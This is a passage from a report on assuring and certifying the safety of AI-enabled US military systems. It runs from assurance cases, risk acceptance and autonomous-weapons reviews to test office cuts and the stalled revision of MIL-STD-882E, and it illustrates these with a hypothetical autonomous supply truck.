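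Neither benchmarks nor red teaming gives a failure rate for the intended use. Testers of the route agent could use benchmarks to discard weak models and a red team to look for unexpected dangers. They would still need a requirement of their own, for example that fewer than 1 plan in 1,000 sends a truck across a bridge that can't carry it. To support that with 95 per cent confidence, they would need 2,995 independent plans for realistic missions without one such error, all from the same version with the same tools and starting memory.

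## From test results to accepting the risk

The supply truck's testers now have sensor logs, lists of known failures, and results from stopping trials and from soldiers who watched the screens. The official who decides whether the army may use the truck can't read all of this, and no single result is enough to decide the question. Someone has to show how the results fit together and how far they support a decision.

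### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers can use an assurance case to connect test results to the decision to accept a risk. It starts from a claim that somebody could dispute, such as "the truck stays still after a collision". The evidence is what testers and engineers have found, and the argument explains why that evidence makes the claim believable. A stack of test reports usually contains evidence without an argument, so each reader has to supply one. A useful case also lists the doubts that remain.

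Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a process for building such cases. The team came from DoD's AI office, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Every system gets the same top-level claim: while it operates within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The programme divides this into smaller claims and works through three phases:

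- Prepare. The programme describes the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse. It defines the claims and decides what kind of evidence each one needs, who will review the case, and how to monitor the system later.
- Establish. The team plans a test or analysis, carries it out, fixes what it finds and checks the fix. It repeats this until the reviewers accept the case.
- Maintain. After fielding, the programme monitors the system, controls new versions and investigates incidents. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk.

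A programme that chooses its evidence before testing will find it harder to lower the standard after a bad result. The process also brings together work that offices usually do separately. In one example from Kapusta and colleagues, a security team looks for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot even though a misleading pattern in front of its camera could make it move dangerously. The gap is easier to notice when both sets of evidence have to support the same claim.

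The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or assign roles for its steps. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can apply it. The truck's engineers would still have to take their severity categories and probability levels from MIL-STD-882E.

### A short case for the truck

No feasible number of trials could show that the truck meets its target on open roads, where it meets people about 1,000 times in its life. Suppose the army therefore proposes to use it only on fenced routes with an escort. The claim might read:

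*On fenced routes with an escort, in daylight and clear air, the truck with detector version 12 delivers supplies at up to 40 km/h. The chance that a given truck ever hits someone is below 1 in 1,000.*

The evidence in the table is invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| The truck fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 approaches to dummies without a failure | Real people may move in ways that dummies don't |
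| It meets people no more than 10 times in its life | 2 encounters in 60,000 km on the planned routes | The sample is small, and someone may cut the fence |
| It stays still after a collision | A code review and 60 live tests without a failure | The truck may not notice a light contact |
| False stops don't endanger the vehicle behind | 4 false stops in 5,000 km, none of which needed a gap of more than 50 metres | Drivers may follow more closely under fire |
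| Monitoring will reveal a decline | Sensor logs and a list of events that reopen the hazard entry | People whom both sensors miss leave no record |
| The truck is still useful with these limits | It delivered 90 per cent of the planned loads in a two-week trial | The army may need the escorts elsewhere |

The first two claims together support the figure of 1 in 1,000, but the evidence for the number of encounters is weak. Two encounters in 60,000 km suggests about seven in a lifetime of 200,000 km, which is below ten. With so few encounters, however, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the lifetime average is below 21.

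With 21 encounters, the chance of hitting someone rises to about 1 in 476. That moves the probability from Remote to Occasional, so the risk rises from Serious to High. Combining two upper limits is cautious, but the evidence can't rule out the higher rating. Another 33,000 approaches without a failure would bring the limit back below 1 in 1,000, and ten trucks could complete them in about 275 hours each.

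### What a persuasive case can hide

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case should have revealed the danger. The people who worked on it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years.

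Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in it and have accepted the case made for it. Stakeholders may be confident because the evidence is good, but also because they trust the company or are worn out by the review process. The truck's programme could guard against this by asking an outside engineer to write the best possible argument that the truck is unsafe, and giving it to the decision maker alongside the original case.

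Small doubts about individual claims also add up. If each of the truck's six claims independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 74 per cent, which a summary chart with six green ticks would not show.

Several pieces of evidence may share one weakness. Suppose the developers' training pictures include the same model of dummy that the testers use. The detector may have learned to recognise the dummy's plastic face, and 30,000 successful approaches would then be little evidence of how well it detects real people. A simulation with digital copies of that dummy would seem to confirm the result but would have the same flaw.

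The limits in the claim are also easy to overlook. If a commander sends the truck down an open road in an emergency, it will meet people far more often. The claim will still be true but will no longer describe how the army uses the truck.

### One model problem, several approvals

A programme needs approvals from several authorities, and each asks about a different kind of harm. A table in the Department of Defense (DoD) AI guidebook links six typical problems of learned models to these approvals. The version below shortens it and combines some columns. "Responsible AI" is DoD's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, ethical and trustworthy.

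| Model problem | Safety and airworthiness | Cybersecurity | Autonomous weapons review | Other approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Missing or unrepresentative conditions | Corrupted or insecure data | Attacks on unintended targets | Responsible AI: bias and privacy |
| Interaction with people | Whether the concept of employment is sound | – | Loss of control, unintended attacks | Joint interoperability: human factors |
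| Brittleness | Unpredictable behaviour | – | Unintended attacks | Responsible AI: reliability |
| Poor robustness | Worst-case behaviour | Worst-case behaviour | Unintended attacks, loss of control | Joint interoperability: emergent behaviour |
| Vulnerability to an enemy | Whether safeguards still work | Deceptive inputs | Loss of control | Responsible AI: human control |
| Development process | – | Insecure suppliers | – | Responsible AI: traceability |

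The full table also covers VV&A of the data and the model. For testers, its main use is to show who else needs a result. Suppose they find that a striped blanket hides a person from the truck's camera. The safety engineers need to know because soldiers carry blankets, and the cybersecurity team because an enemy could use the pattern deliberately. If the testers record the lighting, the distance and the raw sensor data, both groups can use the same trials.

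An empty cell in the table can still matter for safety. The table lists no safety concern for the development process, yet that process caused the chemical detector's false alarms. A safety engineer should therefore ask what the training rewarded. The table also doesn't specify how much evidence each authority wants, so testers have to find that out before they design the trials.

DoD expects the programme manager to set up a test planning group that covers all the certifications. Approval from one authority doesn't replace approval from another.

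### Who may accept the remaining risk

MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of official to DoD policy. DoD Instruction 5000.88, the department's 2020 policy on engineering, assigns the levels as follows:

| Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who is the military service's top acquisition official |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes |
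| Medium or Low | The programme manager |

A representative of the users must formally agree before a High or Serious risk can be accepted. In November 2025 DoD announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, so the person who accepts Serious risks may have a different title.

The rating therefore also determines who has to sign to accept the risk. If the truck meets people ten times in its life, the risk is Serious and goes to the middle level for acceptance. If it meets them 21 times, the risk is High and goes to the top of the service. The unit of exposure matters just as much, because a programme manager who rates the accident per kilometre instead of per truck's life could accept the risk alone. Reviewers should therefore check the unit before checking who signed.

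Unless the programme completes the code analysis or the service approves a substitute, the software's contribution to risk counts as High. In that case, the service's top acquisition official will have to decide whether to accept the truck's risk, even if the trials go well.

The users' representative speaks for the soldiers who need supplies and work near the truck. The truck may also hit civilians beside the road, who have no equivalent representative in this process. The assurance case should therefore state separately how many of the expected encounters involve civilians.

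### The two reviews of autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09 adds senior reviews for some autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The supply truck is not an autonomous weapon, but if the army mounted a gun on it that chose its own targets, the programme would need approval twice under the January 2023 version of the directive.

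The first review happens before formal development. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and plans to assess whether commanders and operators could exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, whether the weapon could stay within the time and area its commander intended, and whether the test plans are adequate. The programme also needs a preliminary legal review.

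The second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in place of the research head. By then the programme needs results showing that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that trained operators can understand its controls. The evidence has to be proportionate to the consequences of an unintended attack or a loss of control. For the gun truck, that would include trials in which people surrender, civilians cross the road and the radio link fails.

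Some weapons are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed ships from sudden attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive most of the requirements, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

The February 2025 guidebook and Kapusta and colleagues both rely on the 2023 directive. In January 2026, however, the defense secretary told DoD's AI office to align existing AI policy with a new strategy that puts speed first. A programme planning a review should therefore check the directive's current text, especially the list of exemptions.

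### The Army's adapted assessment for aviation software

The safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command must certify that equipment is safe before the Army releases it to soldiers. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 slide deck by Mutuel, describes how the office was changing its methods. Mutuel thought the existing safety requirements probably did not suit AI. The office expected to receive applications ranging from decision aids to automation that a person can override, but not automation that nobody can override.

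The office expands the search for hazards by adding System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Analysts first list the people with a stake in the system and what each could lose. For a planned reconnaissance helicopter, the list includes commanders, aircrew, mechanics, scouts on the ground and noncombatants. The analysts then map who controls what and look for harmful commands and their causes. The results provide safety requirements and test cases for the usual eight steps.

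Another change is to combine the engineers' assessment of the equipment's risk with the commander's assessment of the operation's risk, which the Army has traditionally kept separate. With separate assessments, engineers might approve a design for the supply truck that depends on fences, while a commander chooses a route without them. Under a combined assessment, the engineers would have to examine that route, and the unit that receives the truck would have to report how it performs.

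The office had also begun to revise its software safety regulation. The revision covers the severity and control categories, the level of rigor, the treatment of defects, and the criteria for judging software changes. It could eventually help with the truck's code analysis, but Mutuel does not specify what engineers should do instead of reading a neural network's code.

The office tried the method on a group of future Army aircraft and the small drones they would launch. The analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases covering several disciplines. Mutuel doesn't say how many of either there were, or compare the method with the older one. The Army cancelled the reconnaissance helicopter in February 2024, so its analysis can't be checked against accidents in service. Mutuel regards the method as a way forward but not a complete solution, and stresses that its success depends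 on the team. A team without an operator or a mechanic may miss things that only they would know.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The programme that builds a system usually also assembles its assurance case, so the decision maker needs someone independent to check the case. In operational testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation does much of this checking. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff.

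GAO published the office's authorised civilian positions by area in June 2026. The totals below add up its figures, which exclude military staff.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
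| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other accounts give a higher number of posts before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts. A letter to Hegseth from members of the House and Senate armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), reports a cut from 126 posts to 30 and cites the same GAO report. All the sources give 30 as the number that remained. By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, but the land group, the one most relevant to a supply truck, had only 5 of its original 19.

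The office also shortened the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, which GAO attributed to several factors. The number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3 before the cuts to 5.8 in June 2025, then fell to 3.8 in January 2026. Much of that fall came from the shorter list, since the January figure would have been 5.9 with the old list of 265.

According to GAO, the officers who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented operational shortfalls. For AI, the loss of expertise may matter more than the extra work. An officer who knows ships but not machine learning might count every picture from one approach as an independent trial.

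The officers were describing a risk, and GAO did not count weapons that had reached troops with such shortfalls. The summary line above Scanlon's *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) presents the shortfalls as having already happened. The officers also had an interest in a larger staff. But undocumented shortfalls are hard to count, so the lack of a figure is not reassuring.

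Other changes made the work harder. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the officers had fewer secure rooms for examining classified programmes. They also worried that the military services might avoid some tests by using the middle tier, a fast acquisition route. The letter, citing GAO, reports that only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the oversight list in February 2026. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to increase oversight of this route.

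The public can now see less of the office's work as well. The letter, dated 12 August 2026, reports that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. US law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version whenever the report itself is classified or restricted. The letter opposes the staff cuts and suggests that the removal may have been an attempt to avoid disclosure, but it offers no direct evidence of the motive. Nor does the removal prove that the Director has stopped reporting to Congress. But researchers have lost the most convenient place to compare a company's claims with the Director's findings.

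### Do AI projects follow DoD's own guidelines?

In 2021 DoD set out six tenets of Responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how far projects apply them. GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three agencies. Each answered for one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025, together with most of these counts:

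| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said that none did |
| Will anyone monitor the outputs continuously after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Has the organisation set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 of 10 |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 of 10 |

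The six projects with known risks may be in better shape than the other four. Every system has risks in operation, and a team that has found some can start to reduce them. A team that reports none may have an unusually harmless project, be at an early stage, or not have looked carefully.

The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because a programme with no plan for monitoring may have neither the instruments nor the data rights to start later. Alissa Czyz, GAO's director for the review, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage and that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. The tenets come from a memo, which does not bind programmes as a DoD instruction does.

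The survey shows that such gaps exist in major parts of DoD, but ten projects are too few to show how common they are. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a rate of anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent across all projects.

GAO also looked at the people who are supposed to help these projects. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises several of the findings:

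- The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets. Officials from four organisations said that they had problems in that period which collaboration could have helped to solve.
- The division that runs the programme had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation.
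- Of the 64 tasks in DoD's 2022 plan for Responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

Testers would recognise two of the complaints from individual organisations. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force said companies revealed too little about the data and algorithms in their proprietary models. Solving these problems requires software that works on those networks and contracts that give the government access to the data and algorithms, rather than better tenets.

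GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. DoD agreed with both recommendations, but a GAO representative told NPR that DoD had not carried out either by 22 October.

### The case for speed and savings

Hegseth argued that the test office should be cut because it duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. In his order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, he wrote that some functions did not "support agility or resource efficiency". He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. In January 2026, he argued more broadly that moving too slowly on AI is a greater danger to national security than imperfect alignment.

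Some of the evidence supports him. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In December 2025, GAO also found that DoD's test policies did not fully reflect practices that help good companies develop products, such as involving testers early, testing in short cycles and repeatedly collecting user feedback. The policies for the acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. A programme that follows such policies may discover a serious fault just before production, when it takes longest to fix.

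But that finding favours earlier testing, which requires testers to be available earlier. It gives little support for cutting the office that oversees operational tests. There is also no public evidence for the savings. According to the letter, DoD had given no justification for the reorganisation by May 2026, and by August neither DoD nor the services had addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations from December. The Director's office was still analysing its workload in June 2026, a year after the cuts.

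The stronger part of the argument is that delay can also kill people. Suppose mines and ambushes kill 20 soldiers a year in the army's crewed supply trucks, and 500 uncrewed trucks could replace all the crewed ones. The uncrewed fleet would hit about 140 people on open roads in its lifetime, according to the estimate that includes dust, or 14 a year if the trucks last ten years. Fielding the fleet a year earlier would then save a net six lives if every collision were fatal, although some of the dead would be civilians instead of soldiers.

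The result depends on the failure rate. If the trucks failed in 1 in 1,000 encounters, they would hit 50 people a year, and starting early would kill 30 more people than it saved.

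## Which standards would govern future guidance

The supply truck's programme still has no approved substitute for the code analysis that MIL-STD-882E requires, and its testers have no official guide to safety work on learned models. The Department of Defense (DoD) issued its AI guidebook in February 2025 but left a fuller account of testers' role in risk management and safety engineering to later releases, which are to follow as DoD and the military services expand their policies and standards. The standards that DoD keeps, changes or borrows will therefore largely determine what that account can contain.

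### What DoD has promised

DoD also plans to say more in later releases about generative AI, reinforcement learning, and the verification, validation and accreditation of data and models. It will consider merging the guidebook with the one on autonomous systems.

For safety practice, the current guidebook refers readers to MIL-STD-882E without explaining which of the standard's tasks involve testers. It also cites UL 4600, a civilian safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. UL 4600 requires manufacturers to collect feedback from vehicles in use to find risks caused by changing surroundings or very rare events. DoD reasons that such feedback can explain a failure only if the vehicle recorded its own state at the time. This is a good reason to keep the truck's sensor logs after fielding, but DoD does not require programmes to follow UL 4600.

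As of June 2026, the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* did not list the promised account of safety engineering. Its latest entry on AI testing was the February 2025 guidebook. The log also omits the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, so a missing entry is only weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. The developmental testing office's page, the Department of War's *Developmental Test and Evaluation*, had no new announcements in April 2026.

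Other documents that the guidebook anticipated or relied on have changed more:

| In the February 2025 guidebook | What followed |
|---|---|
| A forthcoming guidebook on autonomous systems | DoD published it in September 2025 |
| A forthcoming general instruction on testing, provisionally numbered 5000.DT | The 2020 instruction was still on DoD's official list in September 2026 |
| A forthcoming third version of the cyber testing guidebook | A binding manual on cyber testing took effect in February 2026 |
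| The joint requirements process, known as JCIDS | DoD replaced it in January 2026 |

The guidebook takes its four purposes of developmental testing from 5000.DT, the unfinished successor to the 2020 instruction. In mid-2025 CSIAC (2025), a DoD information centre, still marked 5000.DT as "future" in slides for a webinar on the guidebook. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is based on the 2020 instruction instead. A programme that needs a binding source for a developmental test should cite the 2020 instruction.

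### How guidance goes out of date

JCIDS was the process military leaders used to decide what a new system had to be able to do. The guidebook discusses how AI affects the testing of each of the four performance parameters and two attributes that JCIDS made mandatory. DoD replaced JCIDS with the Joint Forces Requirement Process on 15 January 2026, less than eleven months after the guidebook came out. The Department of War memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* orders officials to remove references to JCIDS from acquisition directives and the related instructions and manuals. It does not mention guidebooks, so the references in this one may remain for some time.

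Much of the advice still applies after the change. Testers should still check that they can test each requirement at a reasonable cost, whatever the process that produced it is called. But the advice on the force protection parameter, which concerned the safety of occupants, users and other personnel whom a system might harm, was doubtful from the start. The Department of Defense thought AI was unlikely to have much effect on how testers examine this parameter. Yet whether the supply truck hits a soldier depends largely on a learned detector. A programme that followed the guidebook on this point might have left its most dangerous function out of its force protection tests.

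Guidance that names a process or an office can go out of date in a day, while guidance on how to test a detector stays valid until the technology changes. A future release would stay useful longer if it separated the two, for example by moving all references to current policy into a short annex that DoD could reissue on its own.

### The slow revision of MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882 has existed since 1969. Revision D appeared in February 2000, and officials were still preparing its successor in October 2008, when Smith described the planned changes at an industry conference (*Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882*, 2008). Revision E did not appear until May 2012.

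Some military standards have a fixed review schedule. According to In Compliance Magazine's *MIL-STD-461H*, a group from the three services has reviewed the standard on electromagnetic interference every five years since 1993, and a new version came out on 17 April 2026. Regular reviews need not lead to a new version, but they require someone to check whether the old one still works. On the same schedule, MIL-STD-882E would have been due for review in 2017 and 2022.

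In February 2021 DoD's standardization officials decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group, and approved its charter that September. The voting members come mainly from the military services, and DoD's AI office is also represented. The conference slides *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) list three solutions the group may recommend: adopt a civilian standard, cancel MIL-STD-882E, or revise it with help from other standards. The charter also allows a mixture, in which references to civilian standards replace some of the military text.

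The group looked at civilian standards first. It identified 31 candidates and drew up ten essential criteria, as Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports. A replacement had to:

- cover hazards from hardware, software and people;
- apply to any DoD system, whether on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace;
- fit DoD's risk assessments, with a compatible matrix and formal acceptance of risk;
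- set out what a hazard tracking system must record;
- explain the safety process in steps;
- rank safeguards in order of preference;
- build safety into the development process;
- let DoD take part in updates and add its own guidance;
- come with an existing licence for DoD to use it;
- have wording that can bind a contractor as it stands.

Only one candidate seemed viable, GEIA-STD-0010A from the engineering society SAE International, and the group rejected it in December 2022. The standard had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. These were serious faults in a standard that would govern who may send a ten-tonne truck onto a public road. The group also objected that DoD would have to buy copies, which seems a much smaller problem.

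The group's superiors were not satisfied. US law requires federal agencies to use civilian standards when doing so is lawful and practical, and DoD's own rules require it to consider them first. In March 2023 the Defense Standardization Council told the group to ask standards organisations whether they could write or adapt a suitable document, and to identify the faults in MIL-STD-882E. A final draft of the enquiry was ready in June 2023, but in October 2024 DeLuca and Vega still described it as awaiting release.

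The search for faults, which began on 31 May 2023, also took longer than the two or three months the group expected. About seventeen months after it began, technical experts had identified 62 gaps and the voting members were still meeting to discuss them. If the group recommends a revision and the council approves it, the Air Force will publish the changes in stages, first as MIL-STD-882F and then as MIL-STD-882G.

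### The 2023 change on civilian harm

DoD made one amendment in the meantime. Its 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for an update to MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023. The Air Force finished a draft in June, and DoD issued the final text on 27 September.

The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features that could protect civilians, such as ways to make a weapon safe, abort an attack after launch or adjust the size of an explosion. The amended standard defines civilian harm and adds related requirements to its examples of what programmes must identify, write into specifications and pass on to suppliers. For the truck, this could mean requiring the detector to recognise children and people in local dress. Testers would then find it easier to insist on trials with child-sized dummies.

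The amendment does not help with the detector's code analysis. In October 2023, a few weeks after the amendment came out, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) noted that the standard still contained no guidance on machine learning.

### Where the standard stands in 2026

Revision E was still in use in the spring of 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May, cites it by name. EverySpec, an online library of military standards, described it as active in March in its entry *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, although the entry lists only the 2012 text. Document Center, which sells standards, gave Revision E with Change 1 as the current version in *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* in May 2025. In September 2025, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering*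 page still listed the working group as updating the standard.

Based on these records, MIL-STD-882F probably did not come out before May 2026. It could still come out later in the year, so a programme should check DoD's standards database on the day it writes a contract.

### Which gaps concern AI

DeLuca and Vega report 62 gaps but do not list them, so it is unclear how many concern AI. The best clues come from Green, a Navy safety engineer speaking for himself and not for DoD.

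Air Force Materiel Command drafted a Revision F in January 2021, before the working group existed. Its cover letter explained that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software and called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The draft added AI to the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It also provided for an AI criticality index, presumably to do for learned functions what the existing index does for software. But the index and the matrix behind it were unfinished, so the draft did not settle how much work a dangerous learned function should require.

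According to Green, the changes under discussion in August 2023 might include:

- a stronger functional hazard analysis;
- level-of-rigor tasks for AI;
- a plan for managing safety data;
- changes to the other hazard analyses to cover AI.

Level-of-rigor tasks could solve the truck's main problem if they replaced code analysis with work that engineers can do on a neural network. The data plan could help testers obtain the truck's training images. None of the four clearly covers how many tests to repeat after retraining, or how much weight a measured miss rate should have in a risk rating. These two questions matter most to testers, who should raise them with the working group while it is still choosing its priorities.

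The Navy has a more developed proposal. Nagy's March 2022 guidelines, sponsored by the Navy's weapons safety office, set out fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI, using package-delivery robots as the example. Green describes the tasks as sets of questions covering requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing. How many tasks apply depends on how much confidence the programme needs. These tasks are the closest thing to a ready-made substitute for the truck's code analysis, though a programme would need its service's approval to use them.

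DoD already teaches some of this. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course for early- and mid-career engineers, based on MIL-STD-882E and separate machine learning guidance. One lesson covers a criticality index for AI functions, which the standard does not contain. If the truck's contract cites only the standard, the contractor can refuse to do the work the index requires.

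### Rules, contracts and advice

Candidates for future guidance differ in whom they bind. Department of Defense (DoD) instructions and manuals bind the department's own officials. Its manual on operational testing of AI, for example, requires testers to use data that developers have never seen. To get a company's cooperation, DoD usually has to require it in a contract.

A military standard binds a company only when its contract cites the standard, and civilian standards can work the same way. If the truck's contract required a safety case that conforms to UL 4600, the supplier would have to produce one. The working group cared so much about wording because a sentence that recommends rather than requires hazard tracking gives the government little to enforce. The 2023 amendment rewrote one section of MIL-STD-882E in binding language for the same reason.

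Guidebooks and handbooks are only advice, but they can have a large effect because officials who must approve a system often expect programmes to follow them.

### The main candidates

The table compares the documents from which future guidance could draw.

| Document | Force | Scope | What testers contribute | Learned functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | By contract | All DoD systems | Checks of safeguards and reports of new hazards | No specific guidance |
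| Joint software safety handbook and its implementation guide | Advice | Software in DoD systems | Tests traced to safety requirements, including faults and limits | Mainly conventional code |
| MIL-HDBK-516D | Advice, which airworthiness authorities apply | Military aircraft | Evidence for each airworthiness criterion | An Air Force bulletin covers complex functions |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary, or by contract | Autonomous vehicles and similar products | Evidence for a safety case, before and after release | Covers training data and learned models |
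| ISO 26262 | Voluntary, or by contract | Electronics in road vehicles | Tests chosen by integrity level | Little; a companion document covers AI |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary guidelines, in preparation in 2025 | Aircraft systems with machine learning | Checks of data, model and system | Its main subject |
| JSP 936 | Binding on the UK Ministry of Defence | AI in UK defence | Evidence throughout the system's life | Its main subject |
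| Defence Standard 00-056 | By contract | UK defence systems | Evidence for a safety case | Leaves the method to the contractor |

#### American military documents

The joint software safety handbook dates from 2010, when few weapons contained learned models. Its implementation guide breaks each level of rigor into tasks. Testers will find it useful for the truck's hand-written braking rule, because it explains how to trace a safety requirement through the design to a test. For the detector, they would have the same problem with code analysis as in MIL-STD-882E.

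MIL-HDBK-516D, the May 2026 edition of the military's airworthiness criteria, is for aircraft, so it would apply to a drone carrying the same supplies as the truck but not to the truck itself. The Air Force's bulletin deals with complex functions, an aviation term for functions, such as learned models, that are hard to certify by conventional methods. Run-time assurance suits these functions because engineers can concentrate their proof on the monitor and the fallback. Army vehicle programmes could also use run-time assurance, even though the airworthiness rules don't cover them.

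#### Civilian road vehicle standards

UL 4600 is the best match for the truck's detector. It requires the manufacturer to argue that the whole vehicle is safe and to support the argument with evidence, including evidence about training data and rare events in service. The standard sets no maximum accident rate, so the army would still need its own target. It also assumes civilian traffic, where vehicles seldom face an enemy who has spent years studying their sensors.

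ISO 26262 rates hazards differently from MIL-STD-882E. Engineers grade how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The three grades together give an integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most careful work.

Suppose the truck lasts ten years and meets people 100 times a year. Under ISO 26262, it would be assigned level C because a collision could be fatal, encounters happen more than once a month, and neither the pedestrian nor the supervisor can reliably prevent a collision. On fenced routes, where the truck meets someone about once a year, the level would probably fall to B, which would reduce the required software work. Under MIL-STD-882E, the fences would lower the accident risk, but the software criticality index would stay at 1 because it depends only on severity and control.

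*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) explains how military programmes could use the two standards together. MIL-STD-882E offers little detail on which measures suit which level of risk, and ISO 26262 can supply some of that detail. But the two standards' levels do not correspond directly, as the truck example shows, so a supplier's level C certificate can't replace a military risk rating.

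ISO 26262 concerns malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A detector that works as built but misses a man lying in a rut has not malfunctioned in that sense. Car makers therefore also use ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. A DoD contract that cited only ISO 26262 would leave out most of the detector's hazards.

#### Work on machine learning in general

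In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee to write guidelines for building and checking aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The guidelines are called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. By August 2025, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee had published two preparatory documents, a statement of concerns in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024. After six years of work by industry, regulators and universities, the guidelines were still unfinished. This suggests that the problem is hard for everyone and that DoD's slowness is only part of the explanation.

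ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety functions, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, the second needs additional methods, and the third has no adequate methods yet. The truck's detector would probably fall into the second class, which would give the programme a reason to demand extra evidence. However, a technical report contains no requirements that a contract could enforce.

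DoD's guidebook also lists AMLAS, a method from the University of York, among its references. Developers using AMLAS turn a hazard into a safety requirement for the model, then build arguments about the data, the training, the test results and the model's use in the whole system. For the truck, the requirement might be to report a person in any posture while they are still at least 21 metres away. At each later stage, developers would have to show how the evidence supports that requirement. AMLAS therefore provides much of the guidance missing from MIL-STD-882E on how to connect a hazard to a neural network.

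#### British rules

The UK separates its duties more clearly. JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive of November 2024, governs AI across British defence, including systems that pose no physical danger. It binds the ministry's teams, which pass its requirements to companies through contracts. Defence Standard 00-056 covers safety in those contracts. It requires the supplier to make a safety case but largely lets the supplier choose the methods.

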